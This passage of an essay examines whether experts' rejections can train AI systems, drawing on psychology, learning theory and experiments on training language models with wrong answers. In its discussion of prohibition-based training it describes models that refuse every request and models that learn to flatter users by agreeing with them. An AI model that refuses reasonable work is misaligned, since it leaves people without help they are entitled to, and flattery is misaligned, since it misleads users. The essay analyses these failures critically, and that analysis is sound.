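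Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that a consumer magazine had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. The ranking came from seven trained tasters, according to the video journal JoVE. Some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams. A second study of 243 students choosing college courses also found that analysing reasons moved people away from expert opinion.

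These students were novices, and the experts only provided the standard for comparison, so the result does not show that explaining would worsen an expert's judgement. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) write that thinking about reasons is particularly likely to shift people's attitudes when they know little about the subject, so experts should be less vulnerable. Recording the lawyer's verdict before asking for the reason would still be an easy precaution.

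### Tacit and negative knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that we can know more than we can tell. In his best-known example, people can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. This kind of knowledge is promising for training on rejections, because the lawyer can give a verdict without explaining it. But "tacit" covers several situations, and the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

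*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but do not, because they are keeping it secret, take it for granted or do not realise that the listener lacks it. For example, the lawyer may never have told anyone that this hospital insists on storing data in its own country. Rejections expose such requirements well, because the lawyer will object to a draft that breaks one. But once a requirement is known, stating it directly works better than collecting more rejections.

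*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. A beginner could not ride by following even a correct description of the mechanics. Judging by eye or taste is similar. An expert's verdicts could convey part of this knowledge without words if the record includes whatever the expert was responding to. For example, a log of accepted and rejected jams would be of little use to a system that had only the labels on the jars.

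*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and Collins held that people acquire it by taking part in that society. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because the rider must know what drivers in that city expect. Much of a lawyer's sense of what the other side will find reasonable is also collective tacit knowledge. Rejections record how the lawyer applied those expectations on particular days, so they can convey current practice. They don't reliably show how the expectations will change, so a developer would need fresh rejections to keep up.

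Two other writers have argued that expertise consists partly of knowing what to avoid. One was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in his essay *Negative Expertise* (1994). He observed that one way to seem competent is never to make mistakes, and asked how much of what people learn is how to avoid them. He thought this hard to determine by experiment, because knowledge about what not to do does not appear in behaviour. When a chess master dismisses a bad move and makes another, an observer sees only the move made. This is an argument for collecting rejections, because demonstrations also leave out what the expert avoided. A lawyer's finished clause, for example, does not show the versions the lawyer knew not to write.

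Gartmeier, Bauer and colleagues, in *Negative knowledge* (2008), applied a similar idea to professional work. They define negative knowledge as experience-based knowledge of what is wrong and what to avoid in a given work situation, and suggest that it makes professionals more certain, efficient and reflective. Their paper clarifies a concept and, like Minsky's essay, reports no experiment, so neither work measured how much of an expert's knowledge is negative or compared ways of passing it on. Both explain why rejections might contain something that demonstrations lack, but neither provides evidence that a learner can extract it.

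### Whether rejecting mirrors choosing

A developer who asks reviewers which of two drafts is worse would normally treat the other as the preferred one, which assumes that rejecting is the reverse of choosing. Eldar Shafir, a psychologist at Princeton, challenged this assumption in 1993 with eight problems he gave to students. In the best-known problem, students imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also had minor health problems and traveled a lot for work. Shafir called an option like B, with more good and more bad features, *enriched*, and an option like A *impoverished*.

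Of the students asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose Parent B. Of those asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% also chose B. The two figures add up to 119%, but they would add up to 100% if rejecting were simply the reverse of choosing. Shafir attributed this to *compatibility*: people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and B had more of both.

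Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight problems with 1,026 online workers. For the seven problems with two options, these are the percentages choosing and rejecting the enriched option, added together:

| Problem | Shafir, 1993 | Replication, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Child custody | 119 | 102 |
| Holiday destination | 115 | 96 |
| University course | 110 | 95 |
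| First lottery | 125 | 113 |
| Second lottery | 117 | 119 |
| Ice cream | 117 | 103 |
| Political candidate | 113 | 80 |

Only the two lotteries reproduced the original result. The political candidates and a choice among three lotteries showed the opposite effect, and the other four problems showed none. The average effect fell from 0.32 to −0.01, on a standard scale where 0.2 is small. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, had repeated only the custody problem. The entry for Shafir's paper in a replication database, FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, describes that result as small and in the opposite direction.

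Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, accept that the original custody problem no longer works, and argue that its wording has aged. In new surveys, people rated several of Parent A's features that were meant to be neutral, such as average working hours, as clearly positive. The researchers wrote two new versions using features that people now rate as intended. The totals for the enriched parent were 128% among 552 participants and 119% among 564. This is good evidence that the effect can still occur, but it also shows that the effect depends on carefully selected features. Nobody selects the features of real drafts to balance in this way.

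A rival explanation is more worrying for training data. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) favours the view that people separate two options more sharply when choosing than when rejecting. One proposed reason is that rejecting takes more mental effort, which leaves less attention for the differences and makes rejections noisier. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B, and 70% choose A. If noise in the rejection task moves the split ten points closer to even, 60% will reject B and 40% will reject A. The shares choosing and rejecting A then add up to 70 + 40 = 110%, even though nobody has weighed strengths and weaknesses differently in the two tasks. The total for a less attractive option would fall below 100%, as it did for the enriched candidate in the 2021 replication.

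Noise of this kind can only pull rejections towards 50%, so it cannot fully explain the result of Shafir and Cheek's first new problem, where 71% awarded custody to the enriched parent and 57% denied it to the same parent. Some participants may have misread the question, and Shafir and Cheek give simple response errors a significant role. But compatibility would produce this pattern directly.

All these participants were lay people deciding between two brief descriptions. None of the experiments examined comparison with a standard, which is what an expert does when rejecting a single draft, so they are more relevant to preference pairs. Until someone repeats them with experts, developers should not assume that "which is worse?" and "which is better?" will produce interchangeable labels. If compatibility also affects expert reviewers, those asked for the worse draft would too often pick the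 ambitious one with an obvious flaw, and training on their answers would favour bland drafts.

### Models built from verdicts alone

A model of an expert's decisions does not need the expert's reasons. Psychologists have built such models since the middle of the twentieth century by recording many judgements and fitting a formula to them. In its simplest form, the formula is

judgement = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *e*

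where each *x* is a piece of information about the case, such as a test score, each *b* is the weight that best fits the expert's past judgements, and *e* is whatever the formula fails to reproduce. This is also how researchers estimated the weights that clinicians and stockbrokers actually used.

In *Man versus model of man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg tested whether a formula that imitated a person's judgements could be more accurate than the person. He used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged whether each of 861 patients was more likely neurotic or psychotic from the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' real diagnoses. On average, the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for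 the psychologists' ratings.

The improvement is possible because *e* includes random error. An expert who is tired or distracted may judge the same case differently on two days, and similar inconsistency contributes to disagreement among journal reviewers. The formula gives identical cases identical ratings. If *e* is pure noise, the expert's correlation with the truth equals the formula's multiplied by the correlation between expert and formula. For example, if expert and formula correlate at 0.8, the formula's correlation with the truth is 1.25 times the expert's. In practice, the formula also loses some real insight contained in *e*, such as when the expert recognised an unusual combination of scores that the formula cannot represent.

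Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan questioned how much of the success came from the experts' weights. In *Linear models in decision making* (1974), they replaced the weights with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each score should count. On Goldberg's data, the random formulas achieved 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists, and equal weights achieved 0.34. The results thus depended on which scores were included and in which direction they counted, but hardly at all on how a particular psychologist balanced them. A model can predict an expert's verdicts usefully without capturing what distinguishes that expert from any competent colleague.

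Goldberg's setting also made the psychologists' judgements easier to model. They rated every patient on a scale, so the data covered the whole range from one diagnosis to the other. They based their ratings only on a short list of scores, whereas an expert reviewing a contract has no such list. The formula rated patients and did not write anything, so its accuracy is no evidence that experts' verdicts can teach a system to draft contracts.

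A formula fitted to experts' judgements reproduces their systematic errors. If all the psychologists gave too much weight to one score, so would all their formulas, and averaging them would not help. Fitting a formula to the real diagnoses instead of the psychologists' ratings raised the correlation to 0.46. Similarly, a model fitted to the decisions of a lawyer who distrusts small suppliers without good cause would mark down small suppliers every time, even though the lawyer sometimes forgets to be suspicious and approves a sound contract. To discover the mistake, the hospital would need to know how its contracts turned out, which a log of rejections does not record.

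## Theory: how much a "no" tells a learner

Goldberg's formulas drew on hundreds of verdicts from each psychologist, whereas a pathologist could change a ripple-down system by correcting one case. Learning theory helps explain the difference. How much a learner gets from a verdict depends on what the learner already knew and what else the expert could have done.

### Near misses

Patrick Winston worked on near misses in his MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). His program learned what an arch is from descriptions of children's blocks, which it stored as networks of parts and relations such as "supports" and "touches". The steps below follow Winston's *Lecture 15* from a 2010 MIT course.

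1. The teacher shows the program an arch, two upright blocks with a third across the top. The program stores the description as its first model.
2. The teacher shows the same blocks with nothing holding up the third one, and says that this is not an arch. Only the "supports" relations have gone, so the program marks them as required.
3. The teacher pushes the uprights together and says that this is not an arch either. The only new relation is "touches", so the program marks it as forbidden.
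4. The teacher paints the top block red and says that this is still an arch. The program now allows the top to be white or red.
5. The teacher replaces the top block with a wedge, and it is still an arch. The program now allows a brick or a wedge.

Each near miss narrowed the model, and each further example broadened it. The program needed both, and a near miss was useful only once there was an arch to compare it with.

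Winston's method also relied on each bad example having only one kind of difference from the program's current model. If the teacher had removed the support and pushed the uprights together in the same step, the program could not have determined which change mattered. Winston's teacher knew the current model and chose each example to fit it, but the hospital's lawyer reviews whatever drafts arrive, and a bad draft may differ from a good one in many ways. A redline is closer to Winston's method because the lawyer produces the matching good example, but rewriting half the clause removes this advantage.

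Programs can also learn such descriptions without relying on near misses. Winston describes one by Ryszard Michalski that received all its positive and negative examples at once and searched for a description that separated them. According to Winston, its descriptions of soybean diseases were better than those in the plant pathology books. Similarly, Induct matched the hand-written thyroid rules once it had thousands of labelled cases.

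This doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn from one near miss. Winston's arch program changed only one relation in its model. Fine-tuning slightly changes a very large number of weights, and it doesn't mark any difference as required or forbidden. But Winston's program started with no concept of an arch, while a pretrained model has been trained on many contracts, so it may correctly infer which of several differences the lawyer cared about.

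### Counting what an example rules out

In 1952, the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland worked out how much information positive and negative instances of a concept contain. Experiments had suggested that people learn little from negative instances, but Hovland pointed out that those instances had often contained less information than the positive ones.

For example, suppose that liability clauses vary in four features, each with two settings: the cap is high or low, the notice period is long or short, the governing law is local or foreign, and the style is formal or plain. The learner knows that the lawyer insists on a particular setting for exactly two features, but not which features or which settings. There are six ways to pick two features and four ways to set each pair, so the lawyer could have any of 24 standards.

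If the lawyer accepts a draft, six standards remain possible, one for each pair of features. A rejection rules out those six and leaves 18. Two acceptances identify the standard if the drafts differ in both of the features the lawyer doesn't care about. With rejections alone, the learner needs at least five.

A rejection tells the learner more when the rejected draft is a near miss, meaning that it differs from an accepted draft in only one term. Suppose that, after one acceptance has reduced the possible standards to six, the lawyer rejects the same draft with a low cap instead of a high one. The cap must matter, which leaves three standards. This near miss halved the possibilities, whereas a rejection with no earlier acceptance removed only a quarter of them. If the lawyer also rejects the original draft with a longer notice period, only one standard is left, so the learner has identified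 it from one acceptance and two rejections.

Suppose instead that the lawyer's standard is a prohibition, so that the lawyer rejects only drafts that combine two particular settings, such as a low cap and foreign law. Rejections are now the rarer verdict, so they are as informative as acceptances were before.

In 1953, Hovland and Walter Weiss found that people learned less well from negative instances than from positive ones, even when both carried the same amount of information. A computer may not share this limitation. The count also does not carry over directly to a pretrained model, because the model does not start with 24 equally likely standards. It probably assigns higher probability to standards in which a hospital's lawyer cares more about the cap than about formal style, so it would learn less than the count suggests from the rejection of a low cap, and more from the rejection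 of plain style.

### Learning from acceptances alone

A theorem by E. Mark Gold is the best-known argument that a learner needs negative examples. His 1967 paper, "Language Identification in the Limit", defines a language as a set of strings. The learner receives one piece of information at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct. Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes two sources of information. A *text* presents only strings that belong to the language, in any order, and includes each at least once. An *informant* presents strings from inside and outside the language and labels each as belonging or not.

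Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class from positive examples alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. A learner that is also told which strings are not in the language can succeed on far larger classes.

The proof works as follows for sets of acceptable clauses. Suppose a learner can identify every finite set. A teacher shows it clause 1 over and over. The learner must eventually guess that clause 1 is the whole set, because it might be. The teacher then adds clause 2 and repeats both until the learner guesses that these two are the whole set, then does the same with clause 3 and so on. If the true set is infinite, the teacher eventually shows each clause in it, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles. If a learner instead guesses the infinite set early on and the true set is finite, its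 guess is too broad. No acceptable clause will ever contradict that guess, but a single rejected clause could.

Many cognitive scientists have linked the theorem to the argument that if children receive no negative information, they must have an innate ability that makes it unnecessary. Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about what the theorem shows.

Gold's theorem also has limited implications for language models. Gold required the learner to be exactly right about every language in the class, even if the teacher chooses the most confusing order. A model that has seen 10,000 accepted contracts, none of them with unlimited liability for the hospital, can infer that the lawyer would reject such a term, and it will usually be right. Prior assumptions also help, because they reduce the number of sets the learner has to consider. Connell and Brady (1985), in *Generating and Generalizing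 Models of Visual Objects*, adapted a later program of Winston's to learn the shapes of objects from positive examples alone. The theorem therefore does not prove that a pretrained model needs rejections, but it does show that acceptances are worst at correcting a standard that is too broad.

### The information in one verdict

Information theory measures how surprising an event is. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so one with probability one half carries 1 bit. Suppose experts reject 5% of drafts, and the learner can use only this rate to predict which drafts they will reject.

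- One rejection carries −log₂ 0.05 = 4.32 bits.
- One acceptance carries −log₂ 0.95 = 0.07 bits.
- The average verdict carries 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07 = 0.29 bits.

| Share of drafts rejected | One rejection | One acceptance | Average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5% | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |

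A "no" is more informative than a "yes" only when it is rarer. At a 5% rejection rate, the five rejections in a typical hundred verdicts carry about three quarters of the information. At 50%, a rejection and an acceptance are equally informative, and at 80%, an acceptance is more informative. Rare rejections also take more work to collect, since at 5% somebody has to read twenty drafts on average to get one.

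A demonstration can carry far more information than a verdict, but much of it may have nothing to do with the lawyer's standard. If the lawyer could have written any of 1,024 equally plausible clauses, the one chosen carries 10 bits, as much as 35 average verdicts at the 5% rate. Suppose that 64 of the 1,024 clauses would satisfy the lawyer, who picks one of those at random. The pick among the 64 accounts for 6 bits, which reflect only chance or habit, and the remaining 4 bits concern the standard. If the lawyer accepted a draft drawn at random from the 1,024, the acceptance would also carry 4 bits, because only one clause in sixteen is acceptable.

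Now suppose the model has improved and 95% of the clauses it might plausibly write would satisfy the lawyer. A demonstration picked at random from the acceptable clauses now carries only 0.07 bits about the lawyer's standard, the same as an acceptance, while a rejection carries 4.32 bits. On these assumptions, demonstrations are most useful while a model is bad, and rejections become more useful as it improves. The conclusion changes if the lawyer writes the best possible clause instead of any acceptable one, because the demonstration then shows that the lawyer ranks this clause above the other 1,023, which no single verdict could establish.

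These figures assume that the learner starts with only the rejection rate. If a model can already predict that the lawyer will reject a draft, the rejection adds almost no information. The figures also assume an accurate log, and errors make up a larger share of the records for a rare decision. If 50 out of 1,000 drafts deserve rejection and the reviewer clicks the wrong button 1% of the time, the log will contain, on average, 49.5 deserved rejections and 9.5 accidental ones. About one recorded rejection in six will therefore be wrong, compared with about one recorded acceptance in 1,900.

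### What else the expert could have done

The calculation treats a verdict as a choice between two buttons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to almost any kind of feedback. In their framework, the developer specifies a *choice set* C, which contains everything the person could have done, including options that nobody mentioned. The developer also specifies a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option into something the system could do. The probability that the person picks option *c* is then

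P(*c*) = e^(β·*r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ e^(β·*r*(ψ(*c′*)))

The sum runs over every option *c′* in C. The reward *r* is how good the person considers each outcome, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choices are random. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The choice set for a comparison contains only the two outputs shown, while for a demonstration it contains everything the person could have demonstrated. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than carrying on. Punishment is harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. A punishment therefore implies a comparison with some better behaviour that the robot may never have seen, and a bare rejection is hard to interpret for the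 same reason.

A learner can also rule out silly interpretations by considering the options a person didn't choose. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But the person would presumably have told it to stay still if they wanted that, so a robot that takes this into account will keep moving and avoid the water. Similarly, the lawyer who rejects a liability clause could have cancelled the request for one but didn't, which suggests the lawyer still wants a clause.

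This example shows what a learner can infer from a click on "reject" when the lawyer could have clicked "edit" instead. The draft has either a small fault or a fundamental one, and the learner starts with equal probabilities for the two. The table gives hypothetical values for each option, including the effort it requires from the lawyer.

| Option | Value if the fault is small | Value if it is fundamental |
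|---|---|---|
| Accept the draft | 0 | −2 |
| Edit it | 2 | 0 |
| Reject it and start again | 1 | 1 |

With β = 1 and all three options available, the formula gives the lawyer a 24% chance of rejecting a draft with a small fault and a 71% chance of rejecting one with a fundamental fault. After a rejection, the learner should put the probability of a fundamental fault at 74%. Without the "edit" button, the chances of rejection are 73% and 95%, and a rejection raises the probability of a fundamental fault only to 57%. A rejection is therefore much better evidence of a fundamental fault if the lawyer could have edited the draft instead. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback a *meta-choice* and propose learning from it too.

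They acknowledge that a developer can get the choice set wrong. If the lawyer has never noticed the "edit" button, the learner will draw too strong a conclusion from a rejection. Rejection logs should therefore record which options the reviewer had.

Researchers can also use the framework to compare kinds of feedback in simulation. Jeon and colleagues used grids of coloured squares, where a simulated person's reward depended on the colours along a path. Each piece of feedback eliminated some of the reward functions the person might have had. Demonstrations eliminated the most at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for making fine adjustments. Using both left less uncertainty than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

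*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added corrections and emergency stops. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most and stops least. With unlimited feedback, stops were still last, but comparisons did best because they can rank any two paths, while a stop only compares a path with a shortened version of itself. In another test, the robot had to avoid lava and the researchers drew the feedback at random. Here, stops led to better behaviour than comparisons did. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, by far the most important thing to avoid, whereas two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

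This result is encouraging for rejections that experts make when something serious is about to go wrong. However, the simulated teachers knew the true reward and never made a mistake. The reward was also a weighted sum of a few known features, and nobody has a list of the features that make a contract good.

Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function uncertain in ways that matter in another. For example, if every software contract the lawyer sees has both a low cap and a foreign supplier, the learner can't tell which of the two the lawyer objects to, however many verdicts it gets. The lawyer's verdict on a scanner lease with a low cap and a local supplier would settle it. In 6-by-6 grid worlds, feedback from environments chosen to complement each other produced perfect behaviour in environments the learner had never seen,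 while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen ones did not. A developer who wants the system to apply what it learns from the lawyer to new kinds of contract may therefore gain more from varying the contracts than from collecting more rejections.

### Whether prohibitions are easier to learn than preferences

Cheng argues that negative feedback has an advantage that does not depend on how rare it is. Cheng starts from training results, including models that matched standard methods after training only on their wrong answers, and proposes an explanation. What makes one answer better than another depends on the reader, the purpose and many other interacting considerations, so no finite set of comparisons can capture it. Cheng describes prohibitions as finite in number and stable across contexts. Each one either applies or does not, and a reviewer can check it without considering the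 others. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of permitted answers, and after enough of them, any answer that remains is approximately acceptable.

Cheng bases the asymmetry on Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper observed that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, but no number of confirming cases can prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". The logic is sound, but it concerns universal claims, and an acceptance can refute one just as a rejection can. If the lawyer rejects a clause with a twelve-month cap, that refutes "twelve-month caps are always acceptable", while accepting one in a small contract refutes "twelve-month caps are never acceptable". A rejection without an explanation also doesn't show which part of the draft was wrong.

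The premise that prohibitions are discrete and finite holds for some rules, such as a ban on patients' names, which a reviewer can check for in a reply. But factual error is one of Cheng's examples, and a model could make an unlimited number of false statements. "Do not state falsehoods" is a single rule, but applying it requires knowing what is true. Many professional rejections are also matters of degree. The lawyer rejects a cap of one year's fees but would accept ten years' fees. The lowest acceptable cap is somewhere in between and depends on how much patient data the supplier holds, so it varies with context as much as any preference does.

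The pathologists' rules provide some evidence on whether corrections ever end. The need for new rules shrank after the first year but did not disappear, even in a field with far fewer possible answers than contract law.

Professional prohibitions can also conflict, although Cheng describes prohibitions as independent and free of conflict. A psychotherapist must not disclose what a patient says in confidence. In 1976, the Supreme Court of California held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have a duty to protect that person, which can include warning them. A therapist forbidden both to disclose the threat and to leave the victim unwarned would break a rule whatever they did. The law resolves the conflict by making an exception to confidentiality. Cheng is right that adding a prohibition never makes a forbidden answer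 acceptable again, but adding an exception does. Experts' knowledge often grows through exceptions, as ripple-down rules show.

The larger difficulty is that a model can satisfy every prohibition on Cheng's list by refusing every request. It would give no false facts, leak no private data and contradict nothing, but it would be useless. A developer could add "do not refuse reasonable requests", but that is a demand for helpful work worded as a prohibition, and the developer would again have to answer all the questions about what good work is.

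Cheng answers that a pretrained model is already competent, so when training suppresses its bad answers, the probability moves to good ones. Whether this happens depends on the model. Suppose a model gives faulty drafts 60% of the time, good drafts 30% and refusals 10%. If training removed the faulty drafts and kept the ratio of good drafts to refusals the same, 75% of the remaining responses would be good. If the model had started with 5% good drafts and 35% refusals, only 12.5% would be. The prohibitions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the model's original mix of responses. Researchers can measure over-refusal directly, and any test of training on rejections should measure it.

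The paper's explanation of flattery has a similar weakness. Cheng argues that models trained on preference data learn to agree with users because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and that prohibitions avoid this problem. That may be true of a written rule against factual errors. But a user who likes agreement will also reject answers that disagree, so a log of rejections can contain the same bias. The feedback OpenAI used in its withdrawn GPT-4o update included thumbs-down as well as thumbs-up clicks.

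Cheng concedes part of this, accepting that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone are inherently positive and may be hard to state as prohibitions. Cheng recommends negative constraints for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and preference learning for the rest. This narrower proposal is much more plausible, but it leaves out a large part of what experts do. Most of the clauses the hospital's lawyer rejects are legal and consistent but not good enough for this client.

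Cheng's main practical example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written set of principles, which Cheng calls "primarily negative". This partly fits the 2022 paper that introduced the method, where many of the principles favour the less harmful response. But in the reinforcement-learning stage, an AI model used those principles to choose between two responses, and its choices became the training data. The method therefore relied on preference pairs, the kind of feedback that Cheng considers inferior. "Primarily negative" is a less accurate description of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. It includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains the values and judgement that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and it treats unnecessary refusal as a real drawback. It also notes that Claude can always comply with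 the absolute prohibitions by refusing.

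## Experiments that separate rejected from accepted examples

Cheng's case for prohibitions began with experiments in which models improved after training only on their wrong answers. Ordinary preference training can't test the effect of wrong answers alone, because it pairs every rejected output with an accepted one. Several groups have therefore trained on the two kinds of example separately, or changed one while keeping the other fixed. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments models learned far more from wrong answers than from right ones, and in others the quality of the rejected outputs hardly mattered.

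### A model of wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. One question asks which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,615 questions with their right answers. They fine-tuned a second copy on the same questions, each with a wrong option picked at random. Both copies learned to reproduce what they saw, so the second became a model of wrong answers. The combined system, Likra, gives each option the score

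log P₁(option) − log P₂(option)

where P₁ is the probability from the copy trained on right answers and P₂ the probability from the other copy. It picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the first copy gives "salt water" a probability of 0.12 and "table salt" 0.10, so that it would choose wrongly by itself. If the second copy gives them 0.20 and 0.05, the scores are −0.51 and 0.69, and Likra picks table salt.

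The table gives the percentage of test questions each system answered correctly. In HellaSwag, the other test, the system chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description.

| Model and test | Before training | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
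| Llama-3.2-3B, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

On ARC, most of Mistral's improvement came between 64 and 256 wrong examples. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of right examples added less than one point on average. When the researchers used the original Mistral instead of the copy trained on right answers, accuracy still jumped at about the same point and ended well above the 66.3%, so the right answers were hardly necessary.

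Hamdan and Yuret concluded that the model already had the knowledge, because a few hundred wrong answers can't contain the science needed for 1,172 new questions. The probabilities they measured fit this conclusion. Training on right answers made right answers more probable but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training the second copy on wrong answers made wrong answers more probable and right answers less probable, even though that copy had seen no right answers during fine-tuning.

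The researchers also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. Wrong options for the same question helped most, in line with Winston's near misses, and answers to other science questions helped less. Even unrelated phrases such as "is playing the piano" brought accuracy to about 70%, though they contain no information about compounds. Part of the gain may therefore come from subtracting a second model's score, which would cancel some of the advantage of phrases that are probable whatever the question. On these figures, unrelated text accounts for roughly a quarter of the 15 points that wrong answers added.

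The second copy may also have learned to recognize how wrong options are written. The same kind of test-writer produced the wrong options in the training and test questions, and a language model wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag. A log of rejected contracts would have a similar weakness if one AI system had written all the rejected drafts and lawyers had written the accepted ones, because a model could tell the two groups apart by style.

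Likra can't readily write text, and its inventors suggest using it to check answers. Its results are good evidence that wrong examples help a model recognise bad work. The hospital's lawyer could use it to sort finished drafts, but not to produce a better one.

### Penalising wrong solutions

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a program compared the final answers with an answer key. Training usually combines rewards for correct solutions with penalties for incorrect ones. The researchers separated the two, so that one training run only rewarded correct solutions and another only penalised incorrect ones.

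A penalty removes probability from a wrong solution, and that probability has to go somewhere. Take a model that must complete "3 + 2 − 1 =" and gives 6 a probability of 0.6, 4 a probability of 0.3, and 5 a probability of 0.1. The model calculates these from a raw score for each number, and training adjusts the scores. If the model writes a wrong number that had probability *p*, training changes the scores in proportion to

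- −*p*(1 − *p*) for the number it wrote;
- +*pq* for every other number, where *q* is that number's own probability.

Penalising 6 therefore changes the three scores by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. Rewarding a number moves each score in the opposite direction from penalising it, so rewarding 4 changes the scores by −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03. The table shows the probabilities after one full step of each kind.

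| Number | Before | After penalising 6 | After rewarding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 (right) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 5 (wrong) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The penalty raised the probability of the right answer, 4, almost as much as the reward did, but only because 4 was already the model's second choice. If the right answer had been 5, the penalty would have raised its probability only from 0.10 to 0.11. The model would then be more likely to write 4, and a penalty for that would return most of the lost probability to 6, leaving 6, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 0.59, 0.29 and 0.11.

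Penalising both wrong numbers would change the scores by −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, exactly as rewarding 4 does. This holds in general because the probabilities of right and wrong solutions add up to 1, so lowering one total raises the other. The two kinds of training differ in practice because they use only eight of the countless possible solutions. Rewarding a solution lowers the probability of every solution the model didn't write, including other correct ones, while penalising a solution raises it.

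The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B show this difference. The researchers measured *pass@k*, the percentage of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. MATH is the test set that goes with the training problems, and AIME is a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
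| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched the standard method's first-attempt accuracy, and the model's solutions stayed varied. Training with rewards alone made the model repeat a few successful approaches, so it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each than it had before training. The MATH figures are more reliable than the AIME figures because AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

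Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine abilities a model already has. On MATH, the untrained model could solve 96.9% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each. Training with penalties left that figure unchanged but made a correct first attempt more likely. They also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, which is used for long reasoning, switched off. Penalties alone raised its first-attempt score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with thinking switched on. Rewards alone did not bring out this ability.

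With penalties alone, performance declined after hundreds of training steps. The gains also depended on the model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models. Penalties alone improved the mathematics model, though less than penalties and rewards together. Penalties alone and rewards alone each damaged a model that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. With penalties alone, the third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that repeated penalties kept moving probability from likely pieces of text to irrelevant ones. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which every penalty gives a little probability to every alternative, including irrelevant ones. When the researchers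 tested different weights on the mathematics model, the best validation results came from rewards at half the weight of penalties.

### Wrong work that is partly right

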